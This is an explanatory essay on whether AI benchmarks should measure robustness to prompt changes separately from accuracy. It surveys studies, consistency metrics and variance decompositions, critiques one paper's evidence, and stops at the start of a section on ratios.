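# Whether robustness should be measured separately from task performance in AI benchmarks

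## What do robustness and task performance mean in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Many benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to the text they receive. The usual result is a single number, called task performance or accuracy, which is the share of questions the model got right. Nobody can tell from that number whether the model would have got the same questions right if the tester had worded them differently, changed the layout or made a typing error. Robustness is how well a system's answers or success hold up under such changes, which ought not to matter. Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks need to measure it separately.

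Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the text that the tester sends to the model is the prompt. Besides the question, a prompt usually contains other text, which may include instructions, a few solved examples and, for multiple-choice items, a list of lettered options. The tester also sets a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), reports that answers still vary a little in practice. One cause is how a provider's computers process requests in batches. When a simple answer key isn't enough, testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer is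 correct.

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard listed 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it closed to submissions in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). With so many models on a 100-point scale, a one-point change caused by prompt layout can move a model past dozens of others. Rankings also stop being useful when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. Some test suites already report more than accuracy. HELM, for example, measures robustness, fairness, toxicity and efficiency separately, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026).

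### Four kinds of change

Definitions of robustness differ a good deal. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) sort them in *Lost in Vagueness* by asking what is robust and what it is robust to.

Sources differ on what a system must maintain to count as robust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", including when malicious users try to make the system do harm. A draft glossary from the US standards agency NIST, quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), defines it as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) treats it as giving the same answers to inputs that mean the same thing. A system can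 be robust by one of these definitions and not by another. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question is robust in Ashury-Tahan's sense but useless for the task.

The "to what" covers at least four quite different kinds of change.

Most of the dispute concerns meaning-preserving changes to the input, such as typos, extra spaces, reworded questions or stray quotation marks. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Paraphrases need checking because one that alters the question may also change the correct answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) used an LLM judge to confirm that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second model to confirm that the original and the paraphrase implied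 each other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with 92 to 98% agreement depending on the dataset. A few apparent robustness failures may therefore come from paraphrases that changed the question.

Other changes affect the tools of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing its next step and calling outside programs such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate faults from format changes. A fault might be a tool that times out or returns garbled data. A format change might be a database that returns the same record with its fields reordered or its dates written differently. Only the format change strictly preserves meaning. After a timeout, the agent lacks something it needs, so robustness means retrying or finding another route. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends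 reporting robustness under this kind of variability alongside the success rate.

A system may also be used on data from a different source than its training data. A hospital, for example, may use a different type of scanner or a different radiation dose from the one used for the training scans. Researchers call this distribution shift, and some call resistance to it natural robustness. Because the new data contain different items, each with its own correct answer, testers can't check whether the system gave the same answer twice. They can only compare its accuracy on the old and new data, and accuracy may fall because the new items are harder.

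Finally, an adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail. Typos and new scanners occur regardless of the model's weak points, so good results on such ordinary variation are weak evidence of how the model will handle attacks. How much attacks matter depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues write that protection against them is crucial for self-driving cars but may not be relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting how a virus will spread. The experiments by Rabanser and colleagues and by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks.

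All of these differ from repeating an identical run. If a tester sends exactly the same prompt twice and gets two different answers, the difference is due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues call stability under repetition "consistency" and treat it separately from robustness. A tester who tries each wording only once and sees the answer change can't tell whether the wording or chance was responsible. Faghih and colleagues reduce this problem by switching off random word choice. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include two temperature settings, both above zero, among the conditions they vary, so their measure of robustness also captures some random variation between runs.

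### How testers put numbers on it

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items and the tester presents each one in $K$ configurations. A configuration is one particular way of presenting the item, with its own wording, examples, noise and temperature. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right in configuration $j$, and 0 if it does not. Accuracy is then the average over everything:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_{ij}$$

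The average drop, the most familiar measure of robustness, is the accuracy on the original version minus the mean accuracy on the altered versions. Its weakness is that items that go from right to wrong cancel out items that go from wrong to right. Faghih and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They marked each answer from the older model GPT-3.5 as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the mark for each question's original wording with the most common mark across all its wordings. Accuracy differed by only 2.3 percentage points between the two, but the marks differed on 21.8% of the questions.

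Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. An agent that completes 10% of its tasks under both conditions scores 1, which is reasonable for a measure of stability but would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of quality.

Two other measures work item by item. Output consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer in every configuration, right or wrong. Strict accuracy is the share it gets right in every configuration. Strict accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and adding configurations can lower it but not raise it, so a score from four configurations is not comparable with one from twenty-four. If identical answers are always marked the same way, output consistency minus strict accuracy is the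 share of items on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every configuration.

That share can make up much of a model's error. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, took 200 questions from each of four financial question sets and altered them in up to ten ways, for instance by reordering the options, paraphrasing or translating. They put the results to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. Among the 2,014 cases in which the model was wrong, 60% had an agreement score of 0.8 or more. In 77.7% of those highly consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. (One of the ten alterations, negation, reverses the question and so isn't meaning-preserving, but the same thing happened when only the order of the options changed.)

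Consistency still helped predict correctness in this experiment. By the paper's counts, the models were wrong in about 6% of the high-agreement cases and about 34% of the others. But high-agreement cases were so common that they contained most of the errors. The link between consistency and accuracy also does not hold for every group of models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a correlation of 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones, some of which were consistent but mostly wrong.

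### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models each answer 10 questions in 4 wordings, and each gets 32 of the 40 answers right. Model A answers 8 questions correctly in every wording and the other 2 incorrectly in every wording. Model B answers 2 questions correctly in every wording and fails exactly one wording of each of the other 8, with two failures in each wording.

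| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 40 answers | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy in any single wording | 80% | 80% |
| Average drop from any one wording to the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| Output consistency | 80–100% | 20% |
| Right in at least one wording | 80% | 100% |

(A's output consistency depends on whether its wrong answers to the 2 failed questions are the same each time.)

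The two models would tie on an ordinary benchmark, whichever wording it used, and on one that averaged the scores from all four. Yet they would be quite different to work with. Princeton University researchers point out that if an agent's failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, an operator can find those tasks and deal with them, which isn't possible if the failures move about. This favours A. But B would get all 10 questions right if someone asked each one in all four wordings and took the majority answer, whereas rewording wouldn't help A. A user who asks one question once, in a wording picked at random, has an 80% chance of getting a right answer from either model.

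### The two positions

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness to meaning-preserving changes follows from competence at the task. If a question is really easy for a model, it is easy however it is worded. On this view, fragile answers are mostly a sign that the model hasn't mastered the task yet, and robustness will arrive as scores approach the maximum. Researchers can therefore put less emphasis on measuring robustness separately, and users can treat very high accuracy on a task as good evidence of stable behaviour on that task. This view concerns light changes to prompts, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that it may not extend to strong attacks, changes of meaning or tool use.

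Rabanser and colleagues, writing about agents, and Romanou and colleagues, writing about language models, are among those who want robustness tested explicitly. They hold that robustness is a separate property that average accuracy can't reveal. Models with equal scores may fail in different ways, and a change of wording that shouldn't matter can reorder a ranking. A more capable system may well be more robust, but this should be tested rather than assumed. Evaluators should therefore deliberately vary the conditions and report the results alongside accuracy.

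Arguments on this subject often conflate different claims. One is that robustness correlates with accuracy across many models and tasks, which can be true even if particular models depart from the trend. A stronger claim is that accuracy can stand in for robustness, which requires accuracy to predict robustness well enough for the decision at hand. A strong correlation might be enough for someone choosing between a model that scores 95% and one that scores 60%, but accuracy can't help someone choose between two models with the same accuracy.

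Whether separate testing is worth its cost depends on the price and on what is at stake. Testing four wordings takes four times as many model runs as testing one, plus the work of writing and checking the paraphrases. A company that recommends films might decline to pay for this even if it accepts that accuracy is a poor stand-in for robustness. A hospital might pay even if it thinks accuracy is a good stand-in, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests mean accuracy for typical performance but worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The law limits the choice in some settings. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness, though, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, it sets no metric or threshold for either.

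## What is the evidence that robustness comes with competence?

In a February 2026 paper, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the fullest case that robustness comes with competence. They first criticize earlier robustness studies for tending to use hard tasks, where models' answers are least stable. Studies favor these tasks because few researchers return to a benchmark once every model scores 97% on it. But when answers on a hard benchmark change with the prompt, the change may reflect only the benchmark's difficulty.

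Suppose a model has to label a film review as positive or negative, and the review calls the film a waste of an evening. No change to the prompt's layout is likely to bring the model close to answering "positive". The same model then gets a chemistry question that it can answer only some of the time, and it gives option B a slightly higher probability than option C. Replacing a space with a tab might be enough to switch its answer to C, because the two options were already so close. Whether a tester called this model brittle or robust would therefore depend on whether they used only chemistry questions or only film reviews.

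If this is right, robustness should differ a lot between tasks but little between models on the same task, and it would not be very useful to treat it as a general trait that some models have and others lack. Fragile tasks should also become stable as scores rise, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that scores rise quickly. On one set of PhD-level science questions, for example, AI accuracy went from near-random (33%) to expert level (70%) in 15 months.

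### The experiment

To test this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues needed both easy and hard tasks. They chose six datasets with short, fixed answers and used them to test nine open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), from phi-4 up to the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Mean accuracy of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Label a film review as positive or negative | 97% |
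| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 92% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 76% |
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two replies | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a harder version of MMLU | 61% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 45% |

They took 100 items from each dataset and presented every item in 24 configurations, which were all the combinations of four settings:

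- one of two prompt templates, the second being a language model's paraphrase of the first
- two or four solved examples
- no noise, or another character (such as a tab) in place of each space, or 70 random characters at the start and end of the prompt
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6

That makes 14,400 runs per model and 129,600 in all. The models had to give only a final answer, which a program marked by exact match with the answer key, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. The accuracies were close to published ones, so the prompts don't seem to have been unusually bad. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 62% on MMLU-Pro both here and on its developer's model card.

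Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mainly measured robustness by output consistency across all 24 configurations, a demanding standard because one odd answer counts as a failure. They preferred it to measures based on marks because they didn't want to compute performance and robustness from exactly the same numbers. As a check, they also tried two measures based on marks, the spread of an item's marks and the relative drop from the original prompt, and saw similar trends.

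On the line of best fit, consistency rose by 1.05 points for each extra point of accuracy, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where the models scored 95 to 97%, their consistency was 81 to 94%. Models were least robust on GPQA. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also plotted how much each item's scores varied, and within a dataset the plots looked alike across models. They took this as a sign that robustness depends more on competence at the task than on anything inherent in the model.

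Some agreement would occur by luck, so they also set their results against a random baseline. A simple baseline of this kind treats every run as a separate draw, with the model's accuracy $p$ as the chance of a right answer. On a task with two possible answers, the chance of getting the same answer in all 24 configurations is then

$$p^{24} + (1-p)^{24}$$

If the 24 runs on each review were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would be consistent across all of them for about 38% of reviews. Over the range of accuracies on IMDB, the figure would be between 29% and 48%. The models were far more consistent than this. But this baseline is easy to exceed, because nobody would expect the runs on a review to be independent when, for example, the review is obviously hostile and therefore easy in every configuration.

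Another check was an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in correctness each setting accounts for. About 70% of the tests showed no significant effect. Temperature and the choice of template had no significant effect on any dataset. Noise had a significant effect on four of the six datasets and the number of examples on three, but the largest of these effects, that of noise on RewardBench, accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation.

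This is decent evidence that none of the four kinds of change systematically lowers performance. It is much weaker evidence that individual answers stayed the same, because the method compares average scores, and gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

The design also limits what the result shows about wording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made one paraphrase per dataset and used it as an alternative template, so the instructions around the review or question changed, but the review or question itself did not. These paraphrases therefore didn't test what happens when a person asks the same question in different words.

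### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

The 92.4% figure pools six datasets whose average accuracy ranges from 45% to 97%. It mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets, and is much weaker evidence about how two models compare on the same dataset. Some of the paper's own results within single datasets fit poorly with the idea that robustness comes with competence.

OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are about one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, both rounding to 94%, but the larger model's consistency was 78% and the smaller one's was 56%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 100 questions. Still, the sampling error on such a difference is around 13 points either way, so a 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

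The two models each made about 144 mistakes in 2,400 runs, but the mistakes were spread differently across the questions. The smaller model got at least 44 of the 100 questions wrong in one or more configurations, compared with at most 28 for the larger model. The larger model resembles the invented model in the previous section that failed on a fixed set of questions, and the smaller resembles the one whose failures moved about. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would probably choose the smaller model, which is cheaper to run, without being able to tell that they differed in this way.

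IMDB shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The nine models differ by up to 2 points in accuracy and 13 in consistency, far more than a slope of about one would predict. Even on this task, which is about as close to mastered as benchmarks get, each model gave differing answers on between 6 and 19 of every 100 reviews.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who sends a single review to one of these models has a 3 to 5% chance of getting the wrong label, whatever the consistency figure. The strict 24-way standard also counts answers to prompts with 70 random characters at each end, which few users would send. But a company that labels a large archive of reviews, then relabels it with a new prompt template, may find that some labels have changed even though the accuracy hasn't.

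None of this undermines the broad trend across tasks, but it does count against the stronger claim that accuracy can stand in for robustness.

### The same question with tables of data

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues looked for confirmation in ToRR, a benchmark that several of them had helped build a year earlier to measure robustness. It tests whether language models can answer questions about tables, check claims against them and summarise them. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran 14 models on ten datasets. They showed each table in 35 ways by combining seven text formats, such as HTML and JSON, with either the original table or one of four rearrangements, such as shuffled rows. They described the models as "strikingly brittle" and urged other developers to test with several prompt formats too.

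The later paper interprets the same data differently. The ToRR tasks were hard, and the best models averaged only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by the argument from difficulty, models should be brittle on them. Better models should also be more robust, and they were, with a correlation of 0.91 between overall performance and robustness scores across the 14 models. This adds some support to the argument, because the tasks, models and robustness measure all differ from those in the main experiment, and many of the tasks require free-text answers.

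For each example, ToRR subtracts the model's worst score over the 35 versions from its best. The robustness score is 1 minus the average of these gaps. However, a model that scores zero on every version of an example has no gap, so it counts as perfectly robust on that example.

On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness score (63%). Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy (47%) and a robustness score of 59%. The correlation between accuracy and robustness on FinQA is about −0.1 across all 14 models, but about 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B.

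On WikiTableQuestions, an easier set of questions about Wikipedia tables, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores highest on both, with 0.92 for performance and 0.80 for robustness, and Mixtral 8x7B scores lowest on both, with 0.62 and 0.29. These comparisons hold the dataset fixed, so they address the concern about pooling better than the main experiment does. They suggest that the link is strong when models are fairly good at a task and vary widely in ability. It can disappear when a model fails so often that it appears stable.

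### What Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recommend

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues advise researchers to put less emphasis on measuring robustness. They also tell practitioners that many current benchmarks are still unstable, but that models are already reliable on older tasks and "suitable for deployment" there.

They concede that their experiment left out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, as well as attacks and tool use. This weakens the support for the advice to practitioners, many of whom use closed models.

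Lunardi and colleagues found a similar correlation but drew the opposite lesson from it. Their paper, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite, is the source of the 0.79 correlation among larger models in the previous section. They reworded each question five times, so the link between accuracy and consistency doesn't depend on changing only the instructions. But on average the 34 models still gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of the questions, and Lunardi and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should routinely include paraphrases.

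### Later support

The best later support comes from a law school entrance exam and includes some of the closed models that the original experiment left out. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models that reason at length before answering, six of them large models from leading developers and two of them small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Ku compared three prompts on 1,037 questions from ten past exams: a bare prompt, one that assigned an expert persona and a method, and one that demanded a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference.

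Ku also shuffled the answer options, and separately asked each model every question five times without changing anything.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions whose mark changed after shuffling | Questions with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
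| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 25.0% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 29.7% | 35.3% |

The less accurate the model, the more marks changed after shuffling, without exception. Differences between datasets can't explain this pattern, because the results come from one exam. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, since a model with only a dozen wrong answers in a thousand questions has few marks that can change.

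The last column suggests that much of the small models' instability is unrelated to the order of the options, because they often gave different answers to the same prompt. Ku likewise attributes their changes after shuffling to chance, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could still count this as evidence that robustness comes with competence, because their measure includes random variation and the better models showed much less of it.

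A medical study found a similar pattern in models that read images as well as text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports how well each model's decisions agreed across prompts, using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa does not measure whether the diagnoses were correct. In the harder of the study's two settings, which added longer patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947. Weaker open models were highly sensitive to the wording.

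The trend may extend beyond the cases for which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues claim it. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a simulated shop that tries to steer an AI agent away from the best purchase. With little reasoning, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90%. But the models still did worse than they did on the same decisions without steering. So capability helped, but a score measured without steering would have overstated how well the agents cope with it.

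### Tests that complicate the argument

The film review and the chemistry question differ in difficulty, and most of the evidence so far compares tasks or models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) examined difficulty among individual maths problems that a model had already solved. The team was competing in a challenge to predict whether a correct answer would survive a rewrite of the problem. The organisers called an answer robust if accuracy fell by no more than 10 percentage points under the most damaging kind of rewrite, and spurious if it fell by 25 or more.

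On the olympiad problems, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs where two of the four small open models had labels for the same problem. This fits the idea that robustness is a property of the task rather than the model. Ishraq and colleagues then estimated each problem's difficulty from how long a reference model would reason about it. Given one robust and one spurious case, the robust one had the lower estimated difficulty about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There were only 34 labelled cases, and the plausible range is 71% to 100%.

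When they tried the same method on MATH, another collection of competition problems, the relation reversed and the figure fell to 35%. Ishraq and colleagues traced most of the reversal to one kind of rewrite, which the organisers had applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. Among the 39 problems without that rewrite, the easier ones were again more robust. They chose that group after seeing the reversal, so this is only a plausible explanation. Still, it shows how easily the choice of changes can decide whether easy problems look robust.

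In the olympiad result, the rewrite that most often decided the label changed the problem's meaning by adding a premise that contradicted the rest, so the right response was to report that no solution exists. Surface changes such as typos decided 10% of the labels or fewer, though this estimate comes from only seven problems. If it held up in a larger sample, it would fit the claim made by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, which doesn't cover changes of meaning.

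More direct evidence against them comes from school science questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two models with about seven billion parameters on original and reworded questions from an easy set and a harder one. If the argument from difficulty were right, scores would drop less on the easy set. But the largest drop was on that set, where Mistral-7B-Instruct lost 10 points from a score of 84%. On the harder set, both models lost 6 or 7 points. However, 84% is some way short of mastery, and results from two small models are weak evidence against a trend across many.

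Larger models are a better test, and the evidence from them is divided. In the October 2026 revision of *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues dispute the related assumption that scale removes sensitivity to prompts. They report that leading commercial models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones. Faghih and colleagues reworded each question but left the instructions unchanged, and found that answers still changed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which their best models score about 95%.

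## How much of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic?

A model that gets every item right in every configuration is perfectly consistent by definition, so part of the link between accuracy and consistency comes from how the two are defined. A correlation such as the 92.4% fit in the previous section is less informative if the definitions produce most of it. Basic algebra shows how much of the link follows from the definitions.

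### Splitting the variance

As before, $y_{ij}$ is the mark, 1 or 0, for item $i$ in configuration $j$. The item's success rate, $p_i$, is the share of configurations in which the model gets it right. The accuracy $a$ is the average of these success rates.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the squared marks also average $a$:

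$$\text{total variance} = a - a^2 = a(1-a)$$

The total variance in correctness therefore depends only on accuracy. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0475 at 95%.

The same reasoning applies to the marks for one item, whose variance across configurations is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is 0 if the model always gets the item right or always gets it wrong, and 0.25 if it gets it right half the time. The average over all items is the prompt variance:

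$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = a - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2$$

Success rates also differ between items, because some items are harder for the model than others. The variance of the success rates is

$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-a)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2 - a^2$$

When the two are added, the sums of $p_i^2$ cancel and leave the total variance:

$$a(1-a) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

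*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this identity to distinguish noise caused by a model's varying answers to one question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Romanou and colleagues adapt it to changes in wording. Their brittleness share, $V_{\text{prompt}}/[a(1-a)]$, is the fraction of the total variance that arises within items.

Rabanser and colleagues start from repeated runs of the same task, so their $p_i$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds. Their outcome consistency is the average of $(2p_i-1)^2$. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Multiplying out the square gives

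$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (2p_i-1)^2 = 1 - 4\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Both studies rescale an average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Romanou and colleagues divide it by $a(1-a)$, which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Rabanser and colleagues divide it by 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, and subtract the result from 1.

The denominator is easy to get wrong. In their February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues divided each task's variance by its own $p_i(1-p_i)$, which amounts to dividing the variance by itself, so every task with mixed results got the same score, whether the agent had succeeded in one run out of five or in three. They changed the formula after readers spotted a mistake in it.

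The two studies also differ in what they vary. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so their prompt variance also includes random variation between runs. Their full derivation has a third term for variation between identical runs, but estimating it requires repeated runs. They therefore call their prompt variance an upper bound on the effect of wording.

The two models in the first section's invented example tied at 80% accuracy, but these formulas give them different prompt variances. Model A's marks never changed with the wording, so its prompt variance is 0. Model B failed one of the four wordings on 8 of its 10 questions. Its success rate on each of those 8 is 0.75, so its prompt variance is $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.15$.

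| Measure, taken over wordings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance between items | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Prompt variance | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brittleness share | 0% | 94% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.4 |

### What accuracy forces

Prompt variance can't exceed the total variance, so outcome consistency has a floor that depends only on accuracy:

$$\text{outcome consistency} \ge 1-4a(1-a) = (2a-1)^2$$

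For a given accuracy, outcome consistency is lowest when a model has the same success rate on every item. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%, so a model with 95% accuracy gets a high outcome consistency however its mistakes are spread across items.

This builds a correlation between accuracy and consistency into any comparison of strong and weak models. Five models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, each with a brittleness share of 50%, would have outcome consistencies of 0.52, 0.58, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.91. Consistency would rise with accuracy even though wording accounts for the same share of the variance in every model.

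Below 50% accuracy, the effect reverses, so higher accuracy lowers the minimum consistency score and can make consistency appear to get worse. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time also scores at least 0.81, because it nearly always fails. Llama 3.1 8B's high robustness score on FinQA has a similar cause, although that score used a different formula.

Outcome consistency isn't quite independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. In an appendix they describe dividing by the largest variance possible "at a given accuracy level", which would remove the floor, but their corrected formula divides by a fixed 0.25. They concede that perfect accuracy would force perfect consistency, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. That reply works for an agent that succeeds on 30% to 70% of its tasks, where the floor is at most 0.16 and hardly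 matters, but at 90% the floor is already 0.64.

### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy is a much weaker guide to how many items change between right and wrong. A model with 97% accuracy on 100 items across 24 configurations makes 72 mistakes in 2,400 answers. If it gets the same three items wrong in every configuration, they account for all 72 mistakes and no item changes. If each mistake falls on a different item, 72 of the 100 items change. Strict accuracy, the share of items answered correctly in every configuration, is 97% in the first case and 28% in the second.

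For a model with accuracy $a$ of at least 50%, tested in $K$ configurations, the share of items that change can be anywhere from 0 to $K(1-a)$, capped at 100%. The upper limit grows with the number of configurations until it reaches that cap.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Most items that can change, 4 configurations | Most items that can change, 24 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
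| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 40% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 20% | 100% |
| 97% | 0.88 | 12% | 72% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 4% | 24% |

Outcome consistency can hide this variation. At 97% accuracy, the share of items whose result changes across configurations can range from 0% to 72%, while outcome consistency stays between 0.88 and 1. An item that fails in one of 24 configurations has a variance of only about 0.04, so it barely affects the average.

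Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured output consistency without checking whether answers were correct, but on IMDB and BoolQ their measure is still mostly not separate from accuracy. When only two answers are possible, a model that changes its answer also switches between right and wrong, so output consistency can be calculated just from which answers were correct.

Even so, the definitions didn't force consistency to be as high as it was. On IMDB, every model could have changed its answer on at least 72% of the reviews, given its accuracy, but none did so on more than 19%. On BoolQ, either gpt-oss model could have changed its answer on every question, yet even the less consistent one kept the same answer on more than half.

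### Why the random baseline is easy to beat

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that this stability is not trivial by comparing the models with a random baseline that gives every item the same success rate. The models beat the baseline by an average of 43 percentage points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ.

But a mixture of easy and hard items can produce a gap of this kind on its own. Imagine 100 reviews, of which 90 are so clear that the model always gets them right. On the other 10 it has a 70% chance of being right, drawn afresh in each configuration. Its accuracy is

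$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$$

The baseline consistency for 97% accuracy is about 48%. But the model will give the same answer every time on all 90 clear reviews and will almost never do so on the other 10, so its consistency is about 90%. That is 42 points above the baseline, nearly the average gap on IMDB, even though the model guesses at random on the difficult reviews.

This happens for any mixture of easy and hard items. The chance of 24 matching answers rises ever more steeply as the success rate moves away from 50%, so very easy items raise the average more than moderately hard ones lower it. The gap shows that items differ in difficulty, but it doesn't measure a model's robustness to changes in wording.

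A better baseline would be to run one configuration 24 times and compare how often its answers change with how often they change across 24 different configurations. If the rates were equal, the changes in wording would have added no variation beyond chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran each configuration once, so this comparison can't be made from their data.

### Many datasets in one regression

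The 92.4% figure comes from a single line fitted to 54 points, one for each combination of model and dataset, and differences between easy and hard datasets account for much of the fit.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of AI agents. The paper estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between agent set-ups rather than chance differences between runs. It makes this estimate separately for each task, because pooling tasks would count differences between their average scores as differences between set-ups and push the estimate above its value on any single task.

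In the accuracies that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues published, about 87% of the variance among the 54 points is between datasets, and 13% is between models on the same dataset. Even if accuracy had, on average, no linear relation to consistency within datasets, a line fitted to all 54 points could still explain up to 87% of the variance in consistency.

The actual figure, 92.4%, is slightly above that limit, so there must be some relation within datasets. But most of the differences between models on the same dataset come from the two hardest datasets. Accuracy ranges from 34% to 68% on GPQA and from 50% to 80% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 95% to 97% on IMDB. The fit is therefore very weak evidence about models with similar accuracy, such as the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ. A regression that compared each model with the average for its dataset would be a better test.

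### The trouble with ratios

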